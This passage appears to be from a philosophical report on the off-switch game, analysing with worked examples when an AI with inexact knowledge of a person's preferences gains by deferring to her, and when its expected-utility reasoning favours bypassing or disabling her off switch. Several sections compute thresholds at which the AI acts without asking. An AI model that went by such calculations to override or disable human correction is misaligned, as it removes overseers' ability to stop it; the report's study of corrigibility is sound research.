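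Suppose Alice answers the question about the air conditioning wrongly 20% of the time. Asking her without looking is worth 1.04. An AI that looks first will stop in the two coldest states, act in the two hottest and ask her only in the mild one, for an average of 1.76. The mild state is near the point where her preference changes, which is where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

### When the AI sees some states better than others

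The proof assumes that the AI sees every state equally well. Geanakoplos's three-state example shows why this matters. Accepting a bet pays −2, −2 and 3 in the three states, and the agent loses 2/3 on average by using its information, whereas it would get 0 by declining. Reversing the payoffs turns this into an off-switch game.

Suppose the AI may open a window, and the room is equally likely to be hot, warm or cool. Its thermometer works best in the middle of its range. If the room is warm, the AI can rule out hot but not cool. If the room is hot or cool, it can't rule out anything.

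| Room | Value of opening the window | What the AI considers possible | Value of acting, as the AI sees it | What the AI does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | +2 | Hot, warm, cool | 0.33 | Acts | 2 |
| Warm | +2 | Warm, cool | −0.5 | Stops | 0 |
| Cool | −3 | Hot, warm, cool | 0.33 | Acts | −3 |

Looking is worth −1/3, which is less than acting at once (1/3) or stopping at once (0), even though Alice's preference changes only once along the line. The AI sees better in a warm room, but this rules out only a state in which opening the window would have been good, so the plan looks worse than it is.

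Being able to ask again prevents the harm. Even if Alice were wrong 10% of the time, the AI would do best to let her decide in all three states, which gives an average of 1.1.

The proof fails here because the AI's window does not move in a single direction along the line. As the room goes from hot to warm to cool, the hot state drops out of the window and then comes back. The proof still works if the window's width varies, as long as neither end moves backwards as the state rises.

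### Is a fixed margin realistic?

Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, argue that fixed margins misrepresent what people know about their own eyesight. Someone who sees from a distance that a clock's hand is somewhere around 20 can know that they have ruled out neither 19 nor 20. A fixed margin does not allow this. Suppose the hand is at 20 and the margin is five positions. For all the viewer knows, the hand is at 15 or at 25. If it were at 15, they would have ruled out everything above 20, and if it were at 25, everything below 20. So 20 is the only position they can know they have not ruled out.

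Making the viewer unsure of their margin does not help, because it only adds to the possibilities they cannot exclude. Dutant and Rosenkranz instead propose that the margin widens as the hand moves away from some optimal position. They offer two models of this and see merit in both. Suppose the viewer can narrow the hand down to between 15 and 25 when it is at the optimal position, 20. If the hand is at 23, the range widens on both sides in one model, to between 12 and 28. In the other, it widens only on the side where the hand is, to between 15 and 28.

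The value of looking depends on which of these models applies. The proof still works when the window widens on one side, because its ends never move backwards. But when the window widens on both sides, its lower end moves back from 15 to 12 as the hand moves up from 20 to 23. The table applies both models to the air-conditioning example, with the AI seeing best in the mild state.

| State | Value of acting | Fixed margin | Widens on one side | Widens on both sides |
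|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | Sees 1–2, stops | Sees 1–4, stops | Sees 1–5, stops |
| 2 | −2 | Sees 1–3, stops | Sees 1–4, stops | Sees 1–5, stops |
| 3 | −1 | Sees 2–4, acts | Sees 2–4, acts | Sees 2–4, acts |
| 4 | +4 | Sees 3–5, acts | Sees 2–5, acts | Sees 1–5, stops |
| 5 | +5 | Sees 4–5, acts | Sees 2–5, acts | Sees 1–5, stops |
| Average payoff | | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

When the window widens on both sides, the AI turns on the air conditioning only in the mild state, where Alice doesn't want it. It would do better to stop immediately and get 0.

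This does not show that real eyesight makes looking harmful, because the value of looking depends on what the viewer would actually have known at other positions. Dutant and Rosenkranz model the combinations of position and knowledge that a viewer considers possible, and they note that these may differ from what the viewer would actually have known.

Precision often varies for reasons unrelated to the state. *Margins and Errors* points out that a scale's margin changes over time and with its surroundings. If an AI's margin is sometimes one step and sometimes three, for reasons unrelated to what Alice wants, looking is still harmless as long as the AI conditionalizes on its window alone, because the result holds for each margin separately and therefore on average.

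The danger comes from precision that varies with the state being observed. A camera, for example, loses detail in glare and in the dark, and an assistant trained mostly on Alice's ordinary moods may misread her extreme ones. Even then, looking does harm only if the window moves backwards and the payoffs happen to fall in the wrong places.

### Neither too hot nor too cold

Looking can also be harmful when an outcome goes from bad to good and back to bad, even with a fixed margin of error. Suppose an AI can serve Alice a cup of coffee or not. The coffee is equally likely to be too cold, right or too hot, and serving it is worth −2, +3 or −2 to her, respectively. The AI can judge the temperature to within one step.

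If the coffee is too cold, the AI thinks it is either too cold or right. It expects serving to be worth 0.5, so it serves the coffee. It does the same if the coffee is too hot. If the coffee is right, the AI cannot rule out any of the three states, so it expects serving to be worth −1/3 and doesn't serve it. The AI therefore serves the coffee only when Alice won't like it, which is worth −4/3 on average, compared with 0 for never serving it.

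Many everyday preferences have this shape. Music can be too quiet or too loud, and an answer too short or too long. But looking is still harmless with any number of changes, as long as the AI's window never includes two of them. With a margin of h steps, this requires at least 2h states between consecutive changes. The line can then be split between the changes, and the earlier proof applies to each part. In the coffee example, a second acceptable temperature between "too cold" and "too hot" would be enough. Ahmed and Salow's bets violate this condition everywhere, because odd and even numbers alternate, so every window contains two changes.

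Giving the AI different options can also solve the problem. If the AI must serve the coffee but can first cool it or reheat it, its options have a natural order. Reheating is better than serving the coffee as it is only if the coffee is too cold, and cooling is better only if it is too hot. As the coffee goes from too cold to too hot, the better option in each pair changes only once, so looking is harmless again.

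### Earlier results on ordered decisions

The first half of the proof closely follows known results. Athey and Levin (2001), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, study decisions in which higher signals lead to more optimistic beliefs. They prove that the decision-maker then has an optimal rule that never chooses a lower action after a higher signal. For a choice between acting and stopping, this rule is a cut-off. They credit Karlin and Rubin (1956) with the first analysis of problems where the payoff difference changes sign once.

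For such problems, the signals must have the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. This means that when the signal rises, a state's new probability divided by its old one never falls as the states rise, so probability shifts towards higher states. A window that slides up the line has this property because it drops states from the bottom, adds states at the top and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

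But Athey and Levin assume that the decision-maker can identify the signal and has the correct probabilities given that signal. Good's theorem already guarantees that free information is harmless under those assumptions. The cut-off does not depend on those assumptions. The second half of the proof shows that an agent following the cut-off loses nothing by looking, even when its windows overlap.

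*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) takes a similar approach to agents who systematically distort their beliefs. Its appendix examines which distortions still leave more information worth having for a single, fixed decision. This requirement is weaker than that of Geanakoplos's theorem, which requires information to be harmless in every decision.

Economists also have ways of ranking sources of information. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) compares two of them. David Blackwell's ranks one source above another only if it is at least as useful for every decision. Erich Lehmann's requires this only for ordered decisions, so it ranks more pairs of sources. For an agent who uses exact evidence correctly, adding noise to a signal can never make it more valuable.

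That guarantee does not carry over to overlapping windows, even when acting turns from bad to good only once. In the air-conditioning example, an AI with a margin of one averages 1.6, but with a margin of two it averages 1.8, as much as an AI that sees the room perfectly. When the room is mild, the AI with the wider margin must also consider that it might be cold, and the possible loss of 7 is enough to make the AI stop, which is what Alice wants. With a fixed margin, looking is guaranteed to be no worse than not looking, but an AI with a smaller margin may still do worse than one with a larger margin.

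## A person who cannot always know what they prefer

In the clock and air-conditioning examples, Alice knew what she wanted, and only the AI's view of her preferences was inexact. Her own view of them may be inexact too. In *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), Timothy Williamson, the source of the unmarked clock example, rejects the idea that nothing in our own minds is hidden from us, an idea the paper traces to Descartes. A condition is *luminous* if whoever is in it can always know that they are. The anti-luminosity thesis is that almost no condition is luminous. If the thesis is true, Alice may sometimes like a hotel without being able to know that she likes it.

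### A liking that fades

Williamson's best-known example is someone who feels freezing at dawn and warms up slowly until they feel hot at noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, lists having a desire among the other conditions the argument covers, so the argument should also apply to Alice's view of the hotel.

Suppose the hotel would be worth 90 to her at six in the morning, but her liking for it fades steadily until it would be worth −10 at noon. All morning she asks herself, honestly and attentively, whether she still likes it. The six hours contain 21.6 million milliseconds, and U falls by less than 0.00001 in each, far too little for her to notice. The argument has four premises.

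1. Whenever Alice likes the hotel, she can know that she does. Since she is thinking about the question all morning, she then does know.
2. If she knows at one moment that she likes the hotel, she still likes it a millisecond later.
3. She likes it at six.
4. She does not like it at noon.

The first premise implies that Alice knows at six that she likes the hotel, and the second implies that she still likes it a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps through the morning leads to the conclusion that she likes the hotel at noon, which contradicts the fourth premise. The last two premises are part of the story, so one of the first two must be false. Williamson keeps the second and rejects the first, luminosity.

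The example depends on the fact that many undetectable changes can add up to an obvious one. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods in which anyone can see that the first and last differ in length. Yet each rod is indiscriminable in length from its neighbours, which means that, for all the viewer knows, they are the same length.

The second premise assumes that knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan imagines someone who looks at a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put a screen outside showing a picture of rain. The viewer does not know that it is raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

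In *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, Smith gives a shorter version of the argument that considers only the last millisecond in which Alice likes the hotel. If she doesn't believe that she likes it, she doesn't know it. If she does believe it, she could easily have gone on believing it a millisecond later, when it was false, so her belief is not safe enough to be knowledge. Either way, she likes the hotel at that moment and does not know it.

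### Can belief keep pace with feeling?

Safety does not establish the second premise by itself. It rules out false beliefs in similar situations, but Alice might stop believing that she likes the hotel just as she stops liking it. Berker argues in *Luminosity Regained* that Williamson needs a further premise to exclude this. The obvious candidate is that if she believes it at one moment, she also believes it at the next. But this has the same problem as the claim that losing one hair can never make anyone bald. Applied repeatedly, it implies that at noon she still believes she likes the hotel.

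Berker also suggests that feelings and beliefs about them may be too closely connected to differ in this way. Perhaps, once people have done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, they believe they feel cold only if they do. Those who think feelings are luminous usually believe in some such connection, so an argument that assumes there is none will not persuade them.

Srinivasan replies that the argument works even if Alice does not go on believing that she likes the hotel. It relies only on the fact that a person who believes something in one situation has some disposition to believe it in very similar ones. For example, someone who thinks 1,000 marbles in a jar is a lot will be disposed to think the same of 999. So in the first millisecond after Alice stops liking the hotel, she has some disposition to believe that she still likes it. Even if she doesn't actually believe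 it then, she does in some very similar possible situation, and that is enough to make her earlier belief unsafe.

Berker had considered a similar premise and objected that applying it repeatedly leads to a person who feels as hot as if they were at the centre of the sun but believes they feel cold. Srinivasan and Smith both answer that each application moves further from the actual situation, so the premise implies only that such a person is possible, not that anyone is at all likely to be like this. Srinivasan suggests that prolonged psychological priming might produce such a person.

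This reply does not work if the connection between feeling and belief is unbreakable, so Srinivasan has a second version of the argument, based on degrees of confidence. Suppose Alice believes she likes the hotel for exactly as long as she actually likes it. Just after she stops liking it, her confidence is still high but slightly too low to count as belief. Srinivasan argues that high confidence in a falsehood, even if it falls short of belief, can undermine knowledge in a similar case. In one example, someone looks at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. They are 70% confident that the first row is real, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident that the second is. Srinivasan finds it odd to say that they know the first row is real.

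Berker thinks this sets the standard too high. If someone's confidence falls exactly in step with their feeling of cold, and drops below the level needed for belief just as the feeling ends, it is hard to see how they could be more reliable. A warning light that turns red above a certain temperature can't change colour instantaneously either, yet people are right to rely on it. Srinivasan answers that confidence that moves in step with the facts is not ideal. If someone's confidence that a glass is at least half full always matched the proportion filled, they would still be 20% confident when it was only a fifth full. This shows that the confidence in Berker's example is imperfect, but not that the person lacks knowledge. The verdict about the barns is also less obvious than the one about the rain.

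Smith's version assumes that if someone lacks a belief in one situation, they could easily have lacked it just before or after. Suppose Alice can never believe that she likes the hotel when she doesn't. Then she lacks the belief in the first millisecond of not liking it, so she could easily have lacked it a millisecond earlier, when she did like it. In that possible case, she likes the hotel without knowing it. This version would be blocked only if liking the hotel also guaranteed that she believed she liked it.

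In *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, Larrauri Pertierra (2024) reports that in 2020 Vanrie criticised accounts like Srinivasan's for assuming too much about belief and disposition. The paper also offers a new defence of the distinction.

The critics' objections are weaker against the off-switch game than against the original example. Berker accepts that a version of the argument works for conditions outside the mind, such as whether the temperature outdoors is below a certain level. U measures how good a plan's outcome would be for Alice, and her opinion of a hotel she has not yet visited can hardly determine that. So even if the critics are right about feeling cold, some hotels would probably be slightly good for her without her being able to know it.

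### Border cases, ignorance and self-deception

The anti-luminosity argument is about people who are honest, attentive and well acquainted with what they are judging. It shows that they will fail to recognise some of their own preferences near the border between liking and disliking, but they can still know perfectly well that they love one hotel and hate another. The argument also does not establish how wide the region of doubt is. A single millisecond of doubt would refute luminosity but make almost no difference to an AI deciding whether to ask.

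Plain ignorance of one's tastes is different because it can also occur away from the border. Someone who has never stayed in a large hotel may expect to love it and be miserable there. They could correct the mistake by staying in one, whereas no amount of experience would let Alice discriminate perfectly at the border. Srinivasan mentions psychologists and philosophers, among them Alison Gopnik and Eric Schwitzgebel, whose work gives separate reasons to doubt how well people know their own minds. Errors like these could be large and common even if the anti-luminosity argument failed.

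Self-deception, one of Neth's examples of a misleading signal, may be even worse, because people have the most reason to deceive themselves about things that matter to them. If Alice thinks of herself as frugal, she might turn down the hotels she would enjoy most.

### Does a choice require self-knowledge?

Anti-luminosity limits what Alice can know, but only her answer matters in the off-switch game. If she pressed the switch exactly when a plan was bad for her, she would be infallible in the sense the theorem requires, even if she could never know in a borderline case that she had pressed it correctly.

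People often act on preferences without forming any opinion about them. Someone who is too warm may push off a blanket while half asleep. Johnson's *Disjunctive Luminosity* defends a similar account of speech, based on work by Dorit Bar-On. When someone says "I want to go for a run", the words express both the desire and the belief that they have it, and the desire is their reason for both. They do not inspect their mind and report the result, so they do not need to be able to tell similar states of mind apart. On this view the belief is safe when it is true, because a false one would have a different source.

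The anti-luminosity argument applies to the game only if Alice first forms a belief about what she prefers and then acts on that belief, rather than expressing a preference directly by pressing the switch.

Johnson allows that direct expressions can go wrong. For example, a nervous dental patient may sincerely believe they are in pain before the drill has touched them. The AI sees only that Alice has pressed the switch, so its incentive depends on how often she presses it wrongly and how much is at stake when she does, not on whether her correct presses amount to knowledge. A direct reaction may also be erratic when the preference behind it is very weak, but that would be ordinary noise, not a consequence of anti-luminosity.

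Both kinds of answer seem likely in practice. If an assistant holds up two pastries, Alice may just reach for one. If it sends her a description of a hotel, or of a plan to change the climate, she has no immediate reaction to the outcome itself and has to judge whether it would be good for her. Instructions can also change which kind of answer a person gives. An operator trained to "stop the machine unless you are sure" has to consider whether they are sure before they act.

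### A margin for error in the hotel case

Suppose Alice's answers depend on what she knows. As in the baseline case, the AI considers every value of U between −10 and 90 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. Let m be her margin for error, in units of utility. If the hotel is worth U to her, she cannot rule out any value within m of U. So U must be at least m for her to know that the hotel is good.

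If she follows a *cautious rule*, she approves only when she knows that the hotel is good. She then rejects every bad hotel, but also every good one worth less than m. Those mistakes have probability m/100 and cost her m/2 each on average, so they reduce the value of deferring by m/100 × m/2. Binding deference is therefore worth

40.5 − m²/200.

This equals 40, the value of booking at once, when m is 10. At that point 10% of her answers are wrong. The table compares these errors with equally frequent errors that occur regardless of the stakes. With that second kind, the AI stops deferring when about 1.2% of her answers are wrong.

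| Margin (m) | Wrong answers | Average U given rejection | Value of deferring | Value of deferring if errors ignored the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 2% | −4 | 40.48 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 5% | −2.5 | 40.4 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 40 | 36.4 |
| 20 | 20% | 5 | 38.5 | 32.3 |

The AI tolerates about eight times as many mistakes from a cautious Alice because she makes them where little is at stake. When m is 10, half of her rejections are mistaken, and the AI still has no reason to bypass her. She loses 5 on average from a mistaken rejection, compared with 45 when her errors don't depend on the stakes.

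If self-deception instead led Alice to reject only the hotels she would enjoy most, and she answered correctly about the rest, even fewer mistakes would remove the AI's reason to ask her. It would do better to book without asking once about 0.6% of her answers were wrong.

Suppose the AI's belief is uniform from −L to H, with a positive average. The AI then has reason to defer to a cautious person as long as the margin m is at most L, the worst loss the AI thinks possible.

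| AI's belief about U | Largest margin at which it defers | Wrong answers at that margin | Limit if errors ignored the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40 | 40% | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10 | 10% | 1.2% |
| −5 to 95 | 5 | 5% | 0.3% |

A margin does not remove Neth's problem, because an AI still tolerates less error as it becomes more confident. For any fixed margin above zero, a confident enough AI would not defer to a cautious person. But its tolerance for error falls much more slowly than it would if the errors did not depend on the stakes.

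The AI does not need to know the margin m exactly, although uncertainty about it weakens the incentive to ask. The loss grows with the square of m, so wide margins raise the expected loss more than narrow ones reduce it. If the AI thought that m was equally likely to be 2 or 14, the average margin would be 8, but the expected loss would be the same as for a known margin of 10, and the AI would gain nothing by asking.

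### When similar feelings hide different values

This tolerance depends on the assumption that options Alice cannot tell apart are also close in value. But two plans can feel almost the same to her and still turn out very differently for her.

Suppose the AI can accept a job abroad on Alice's behalf. The outcome depends on how attached she is to her home town, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI considers every level equally likely. If her attachment is below 90, she will settle in and the move is worth 45 to her. If it is 90 or more, she will never settle and the move is worth −5. Accepting at once is worth 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 5 = 40, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, as with the hotel.

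Now let her margin be m points on the scale of attachment. She knows that she would settle only if her attachment is below 90 − m, so if she is cautious, deferring is worth

(90 − m)/100 × 45 = 40.5 − 0.45m.

Once m exceeds about 1.1, the AI does better by accepting without asking, even though only 1.1% of her answers are wrong at that point. All her mistakes are still border cases, but each now loses her 45. The limit is about as low as it is for errors that don't depend on the stakes.

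Someone may be unable to tell whether they slightly want a child or slightly don't, even though their life may go much better one way than the other. The same may often be true of choices about careers or where to live. So when a person is nearly indifferent between options, an AI cannot infer that the choice matters little.

### Two one-sided results

Alice could also follow a *permissive rule* and reject only what she knows to be bad. Each rule guarantees one half of the theorem for an infallible person, whatever the AI believes about U and however wide Alice's margin is. The results and their proofs are new to this report and are derived from the test for binding deference.

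**If the person rejects only what they know to be bad, binding deference is never worse than acting.** Nobody can know something false, so every action the person rejects is bad for them. The average of U given rejection is therefore negative, and the first part of the test holds. If the person never rejects anything, deferring and acting are worth the same.

**If the person approves only what they know to be good, binding deference is never worse than switching off.** Every action they approve is good for them, so the average of U given approval cannot be negative and the second part of the test holds. If they never approve anything, deferring and switching off are worth the same.

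Both results require the AI to be certain that the person follows the rule. Slight mistakes in applying the rule do not affect the results, though, which matters because people cannot always know whether they know something. Srinivasan argues that if no condition is luminous, people can break any rule without realising it, and so without being to blame. With a margin of 10, for example, Alice might approve a hotel worth 4 because she wrongly thinks she knows that it is good. This breaks the cautious rule, but the hotel is still good. She would approve a bad hotel only if her misjudgement about what she knows were larger than the margin.

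Accidents are more serious. Suppose Alice is permissive, her margin is 5, and she sometimes hits the switch by mistake when she means to approve. If this happens more than about 0.9% of the time, the AI in the hotel case does better to book without asking.

The rules also refer to knowledge and not to justified belief, which matters because a justified belief can be false. Berker calls a condition *lustrous* if anyone in it can always justifiably believe that they are, and argues that a condition can be lustrous without being luminous. This suggests another way to get the first result. Suppose liking a hotel is lustrous, and Alice approves a hotel whenever she can justifiably believe that she likes it. Then she will approve every hotel she likes. She may also approve some that she doesn't like, but every hotel she rejects will be bad for her, so the AI has no reason to book without asking.

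### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

The permissive rule gives the AI a reason not to bypass Alice, but it does so by making her slow to press the switch. In the hotel case, deferring to a permissive Alice is worth 40.5 − m²/200 when m is at most 10, the same as deferring to a cautious Alice. When m is above 10, no hotel the AI thinks possible is bad enough for her to know that it is bad. She then never presses the switch, so deferring stays worth 40, and the AI has no reason to disable a switch it does not expect her to use.

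In the case of the fading preference, suppose the hotel is already booked, Alice can cancel at any time, and her margin is 5. She cancels 18 minutes after she has stopped liking it if she is permissive, and 18 minutes before if she is cautious. Cancelling late may be harmless with a hotel booking, but not with a plan that becomes harder to reverse the longer it runs.

The permissive rule does especially badly when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. If, in the example of the job abroad, settling in is worth only 5 to Alice and failing to settle is worth −40, then accepting without asking is worth 0.5 and asking an infallible Alice is worth 4.5.

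| Margin on the attachment scale | Deferring if Alice is cautious | Deferring if Alice is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.5 |

Here the AI would have reason to defer to Alice under either rule, and the cautious rule is better for her. The permissive rule is needed to give the AI that reason only when it is already confident that the plan is good, and an AI that is wrongly confident is the kind people most need to stop.

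The permissive rule still lets people stop clear disasters. If Alice can tell that a plan would be terrible for her, she will press the switch, and the AI will have had no reason to disable it beforehand. The danger is from plans whose harm she cannot recognise in time, including plans that feel to her much like harmless ones.

Alice could follow both rules at once, and so secure both guarantees, only if she never faced an unclear case. Smithies calls a condition *transparent* if people can always know whether it obtains. This is stronger than luminosity. If liking a hotel were merely luminous, a cautious Alice would know of every good hotel that it was good, so she would be infallible. People whose preferences are not transparent need either a way to settle unclear cases or a third answer besides yes and no.

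### Does the person's rationality have to be common knowledge?

Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The off-switch argument does not require this assumption. Alice moves last and only has to compare the outcomes with and without the plan, so she needs no beliefs about the AI. The AI needs a belief about how she will answer, but she does not have to know about that belief.

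The original theorem assumes the AI is certain that Alice is infallible, but in a particular case the AI can have reason to defer without being certain. Suppose it thinks that Alice is either infallible or answers by tossing a coin. In the hotel case, deferring is worth 40.5 if she is infallible and 20 if she tosses a coin, so the AI has reason to defer if it is at least about 97.6% confident that she is infallible.

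Fortunately, the argument does not require more, because margins for error add up. If Alice's margin is 10, a hotel must be worth at least 10 to her for her to know that it is good. For her to know that she knows this, it must be worth at least 20. Below 20, she could not rule out that it is worth less than 10, in which case she would not know it is good. Each further layer takes another 10. Even a hotel worth 90, the best the AI thinks possible, allows only nine layers, so it could never be common knowledge that a hotel was good for her.

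More layers of belief matter when Alice can learn something from being asked, as in the file-deletion game. She then needs to understand when the AI asks, and the AI has to predict how she will interpret the question. This still requires only a few layers, and the AI can often skip the last one by predicting her answer from her past answers.

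## Repairs that change how the AI uses the answer

Philosophers have proposed several ways to keep free evidence valuable for an agent that cannot tell exactly what evidence it has. The four-position case is a hard test for these proposals. Looking at Alice's face before deciding was worth −0.5, because the AI then acted only when she objected. Acting at once was worth 0.1, and letting an infallible Alice decide was worth 0.6.

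### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow conclude from their examples of losing bets that looking is worthwhile only as a way to make one's act depend on how things are. They therefore replace Good's theorem with *Conditionality*, the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. A question here is a partition whose cells are the possible complete answers.

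An agent that bases its act on the answer to a question can choose any way of matching acts to answers. In the four-position case, if the question is whether Alice approves and the AI can either act or stop, it has four patterns to choose from.

| Pattern | If Alice approves | If Alice objects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act regardless | Act | Act | 0.1 |
| Stop regardless | Stop | Stop | 0 |
| Follow her view | Act | Stop | 0.6 |
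| Go against her view | Stop | Act | −0.5 |

The proof of Conditionality is short. Let M be a finite set of acts, and let M* be the set of all patterns that assign an act from M to each answer. For every act in M, there is a pattern in M* that assigns that act to every answer, and its outcome is the same as the act's in every state. M* therefore contains everything in M, and the best option in a set is never worse than the best option in a part of that set. So, for any way V of valuing options,

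max V over M* ≥ max V over M.

This proof assumes only that the agent ranks its options consistently, whereas Good's relies on conditionalization and expected utility. The result therefore also covers many theories that allow people to avoid risk in ways expected utility theory forbids.

Conditionality does need a partition, because plans with overlapping conditions can conflict, not because of any assumption about learning. Ahmed and Salow give the example of someone who plans to buy a car if it is Japanese but not if it has four-wheel drive. A Toyota Land Cruiser is Japanese and has four-wheel drive, so nobody could carry out that plan.

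The agent does not have to learn the answer. In another example, someone can program a computer to bet on a coin in a way that depends on what the coin is made of. The computer can detect the material, but the bettor cannot and may never find out. Conditionality still recommends using the computer, although Good's theorem does not apply.

With a working off switch, the plan likewise goes ahead if Alice approves and stops if she objects, whether or not the AI can read her face. If her answer is exact, this is the pattern worth 0.6. In the off-switch game, the AI can act, switch itself off or defer, so three of the four patterns are available to it.

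An AI that looks at Alice's face and then decides for itself also makes its act depend on her view, but it always acts against that view. Ahmed and Salow observe the same thing in the clock example, where looking makes the viewer's bet depend on the hand's position in a way the viewer would never have chosen beforehand.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further premises. The first is that every observation gives the complete answer to some question. The second is that an agent who learns the answer and then chooses will get the same outcome as one who chose the best plan in advance. The clock example violates the first premise but not Conditionality.

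### What Conditionality leaves open

Conditionality counts "act regardless" as a way of depending on the answer. The proof would fail without such patterns, but including them lets an AI satisfy the principle and still ignore Alice. In the hotel case with a 2% error rate, booking regardless of her answer is worth 40 and following her answer is worth 39.7, so an AI free to choose any pattern would book. Conditionality guarantees that the AI loses nothing by having the option to defer, but not that it will defer.

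Ye objects that Conditionality is too weak even in ordinary cases. Someone who decides at once already makes their act depend on the answer to a trivial question, such as how a double-headed coin would land, so the principle seems to give them no reason to wait for real evidence.

This seems only half right. The principle covers every question, including informative ones, and its proof also shows that making a question more detailed never makes the best pattern worse. But Ye is right that the principle does not help with evidence that does not partition the states, which is the case where help is needed.

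### More evidence, more plans

Ye's own principle compares sources of evidence by the plans they make possible. Suppose someone can check a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time, and plans to take an umbrella only when the forecast predicts rain. With the better forecast, they will have an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. No plan based on the worse forecast can produce those same rates.

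However, someone with the better forecast can reproduce the results of the worse one. If they take an umbrella with probability 7/8 when the better forecast predicts rain and 1/8 when it does not, they will have one on 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 80% of rainy days and, by the same calculation, 20% of dry days.

Ye distinguishes *evidence-contingent* plans, which assign acts to pieces of evidence, from *state-contingent* plans, which assign acts to states of the world. A state-contingent plan is available if the agent can carry it out by following some evidence-contingent plan. One source is more informative than another if adding noise to its results could reproduce the other's results, but not the other way round. An agent with the more informative source can add the noise itself, so every state-contingent plan available with the other source is also available to it. Ye proves that the converse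 also holds, and credits David Blackwell with first proving a similar result in 1951.

Having more plans available helps an agent only if it follows the right one. Suppose an agent can follow plan a or b, and seeing some evidence would also let it follow plan c. Before seeing the evidence, it ranks c first, b second and a last. If the evidence also reverses this ranking, the agent will follow a. By its original ranking, it would have done better to follow b without the evidence.

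Ye therefore limits the principle to *resolute* agents, who stick to the available plan that looked best before they gathered the evidence. An agent that is certain it will be resolute should prefer a more informative source to a less informative one, if the evidence is free.

Under Good's assumptions, agents follow the best plan without trying to, because after conditionalizing on a cell of a partition they prefer the act that the plan assigned to that cell. This can fail when the possible pieces of evidence overlap.

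### The best plan in the four-position case

When the AI looks at Alice, it gets an impression centred on one of the four states. Suppose the centre is always her true state. The best plan is then to act if the centre is state 1 or 3, where she approves, and stop if it is state 2 or 4. This plan is worth 0.6, but it goes against the AI's beliefs every time. For example, when the impression is centred on state 1, the AI estimates that acting is worth −0.27, but the plan requires it to act.

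As before, let q be the probability that the impression is centred on her true state rather than a neighbouring one. Acting is worth 2.2q − 1 on average after an impression centred on state 1 or 3, and 1.2 − 2.2q after one centred on state 2 or 4. The best plan is to act whenever this average is positive.

| Probability that the centre is right (q) | Following its beliefs | Doing the opposite | Best plan |
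|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 (act regardless) |
| 1/3 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.23 |

A resolute AI never does worse by looking, because "act regardless" is always among its plans. This holds even if it can't tell its impressions apart, but any gain above 0.1 requires it to act differently on different impressions.

### Can the AI follow the plan?

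An AI that cannot tell which impression it has received seems unable to follow a plan that calls for different acts in response to different impressions. Ye answers that the input to a plan should be whatever actually guides the agent's acts. An agent may misread its evidence, and may even be wrong about how it has read that evidence. But if its first reading guides its acts, misreading the input cannot make a plan based on that reading go wrong.

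This answer is convincing for the AI in the four-position case. That AI always stops in states 1 and 3 and always acts in states 2 and 4, so something inside it must differ between the two pairs of states. A designer could get the best plan by reversing its output.

Ahmed and Salow's defence of their betting case strengthens this reply. They argued that an agent can act on beliefs it does not know it has, as Chrysippus's dog does. If a belief can guide an act without the agent identifying the belief, a designer should be able to connect the same belief to a different act.

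### Would the AI keep to it?

Even an AI that can follow the plan may not want to, because once it has looked, its new beliefs give it reason to do the opposite. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do then. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Mark Machina hold that it should keep to the plan it judged best. Patrick Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld hold that it should make each choice afresh and, when planning ahead, treat its later choices as facts to be predicted. This second approach is called *sophisticated choice*.

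The main argument against resoluteness is that it can require people to choose an option they do not prefer at the time. An argument for it is that it seems inconsistent to judge a plan best, see the event it provides for, and then do something else. Ye takes no side. The principle applies to any agent that is sure to keep to its plan, including one with a device that prevents it from reconsidering.

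A program that carries out a fixed policy is resolute in this sense. The AI in the off-switch argument instead works out at each point which option has the highest expected utility. Part of the argument's appeal was that the AI's own calculation would lead it to leave the switch alone. Holding the AI to an earlier plan is closer to Carey's proposal to hard-code it to shut down on command. Both depend on the AI being unable to get around the restriction.

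Still, a very simple plan can protect the switch. Suppose Alice's answers are wrong a third of the time. Asking her without looking is worth 0.6 − 1.1/3, or about 0.23. An AI that looks and then reconsiders will ask her in states 1 and 3 but bypass her in states 2 and 4. That is worth

½ × (⅔ × 1.2) + ½ × (−1) = −0.1.

If the AI had resolved to ask regardless of what it saw, it would still get 0.23. Since the plan is the same for every impression, the AI would not need to tell them apart, only to avoid reconsidering the plan.

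### Turning overlapping evidence into a partition

Another repair changes the AI's beliefs so that it no longer wants to depart from the plan. Geanakoplos notes that agents aware of their own errors would refine their evidence into a partition, by keeping only the states that would have produced the exact reading they received. In the four-position case, the AI gets the reading "4, 1 or 2" only when Alice is in state 1. An AI that could use this fact would know her state. The same reasoning would identify each of the other states, so looking would be worth 0.6.

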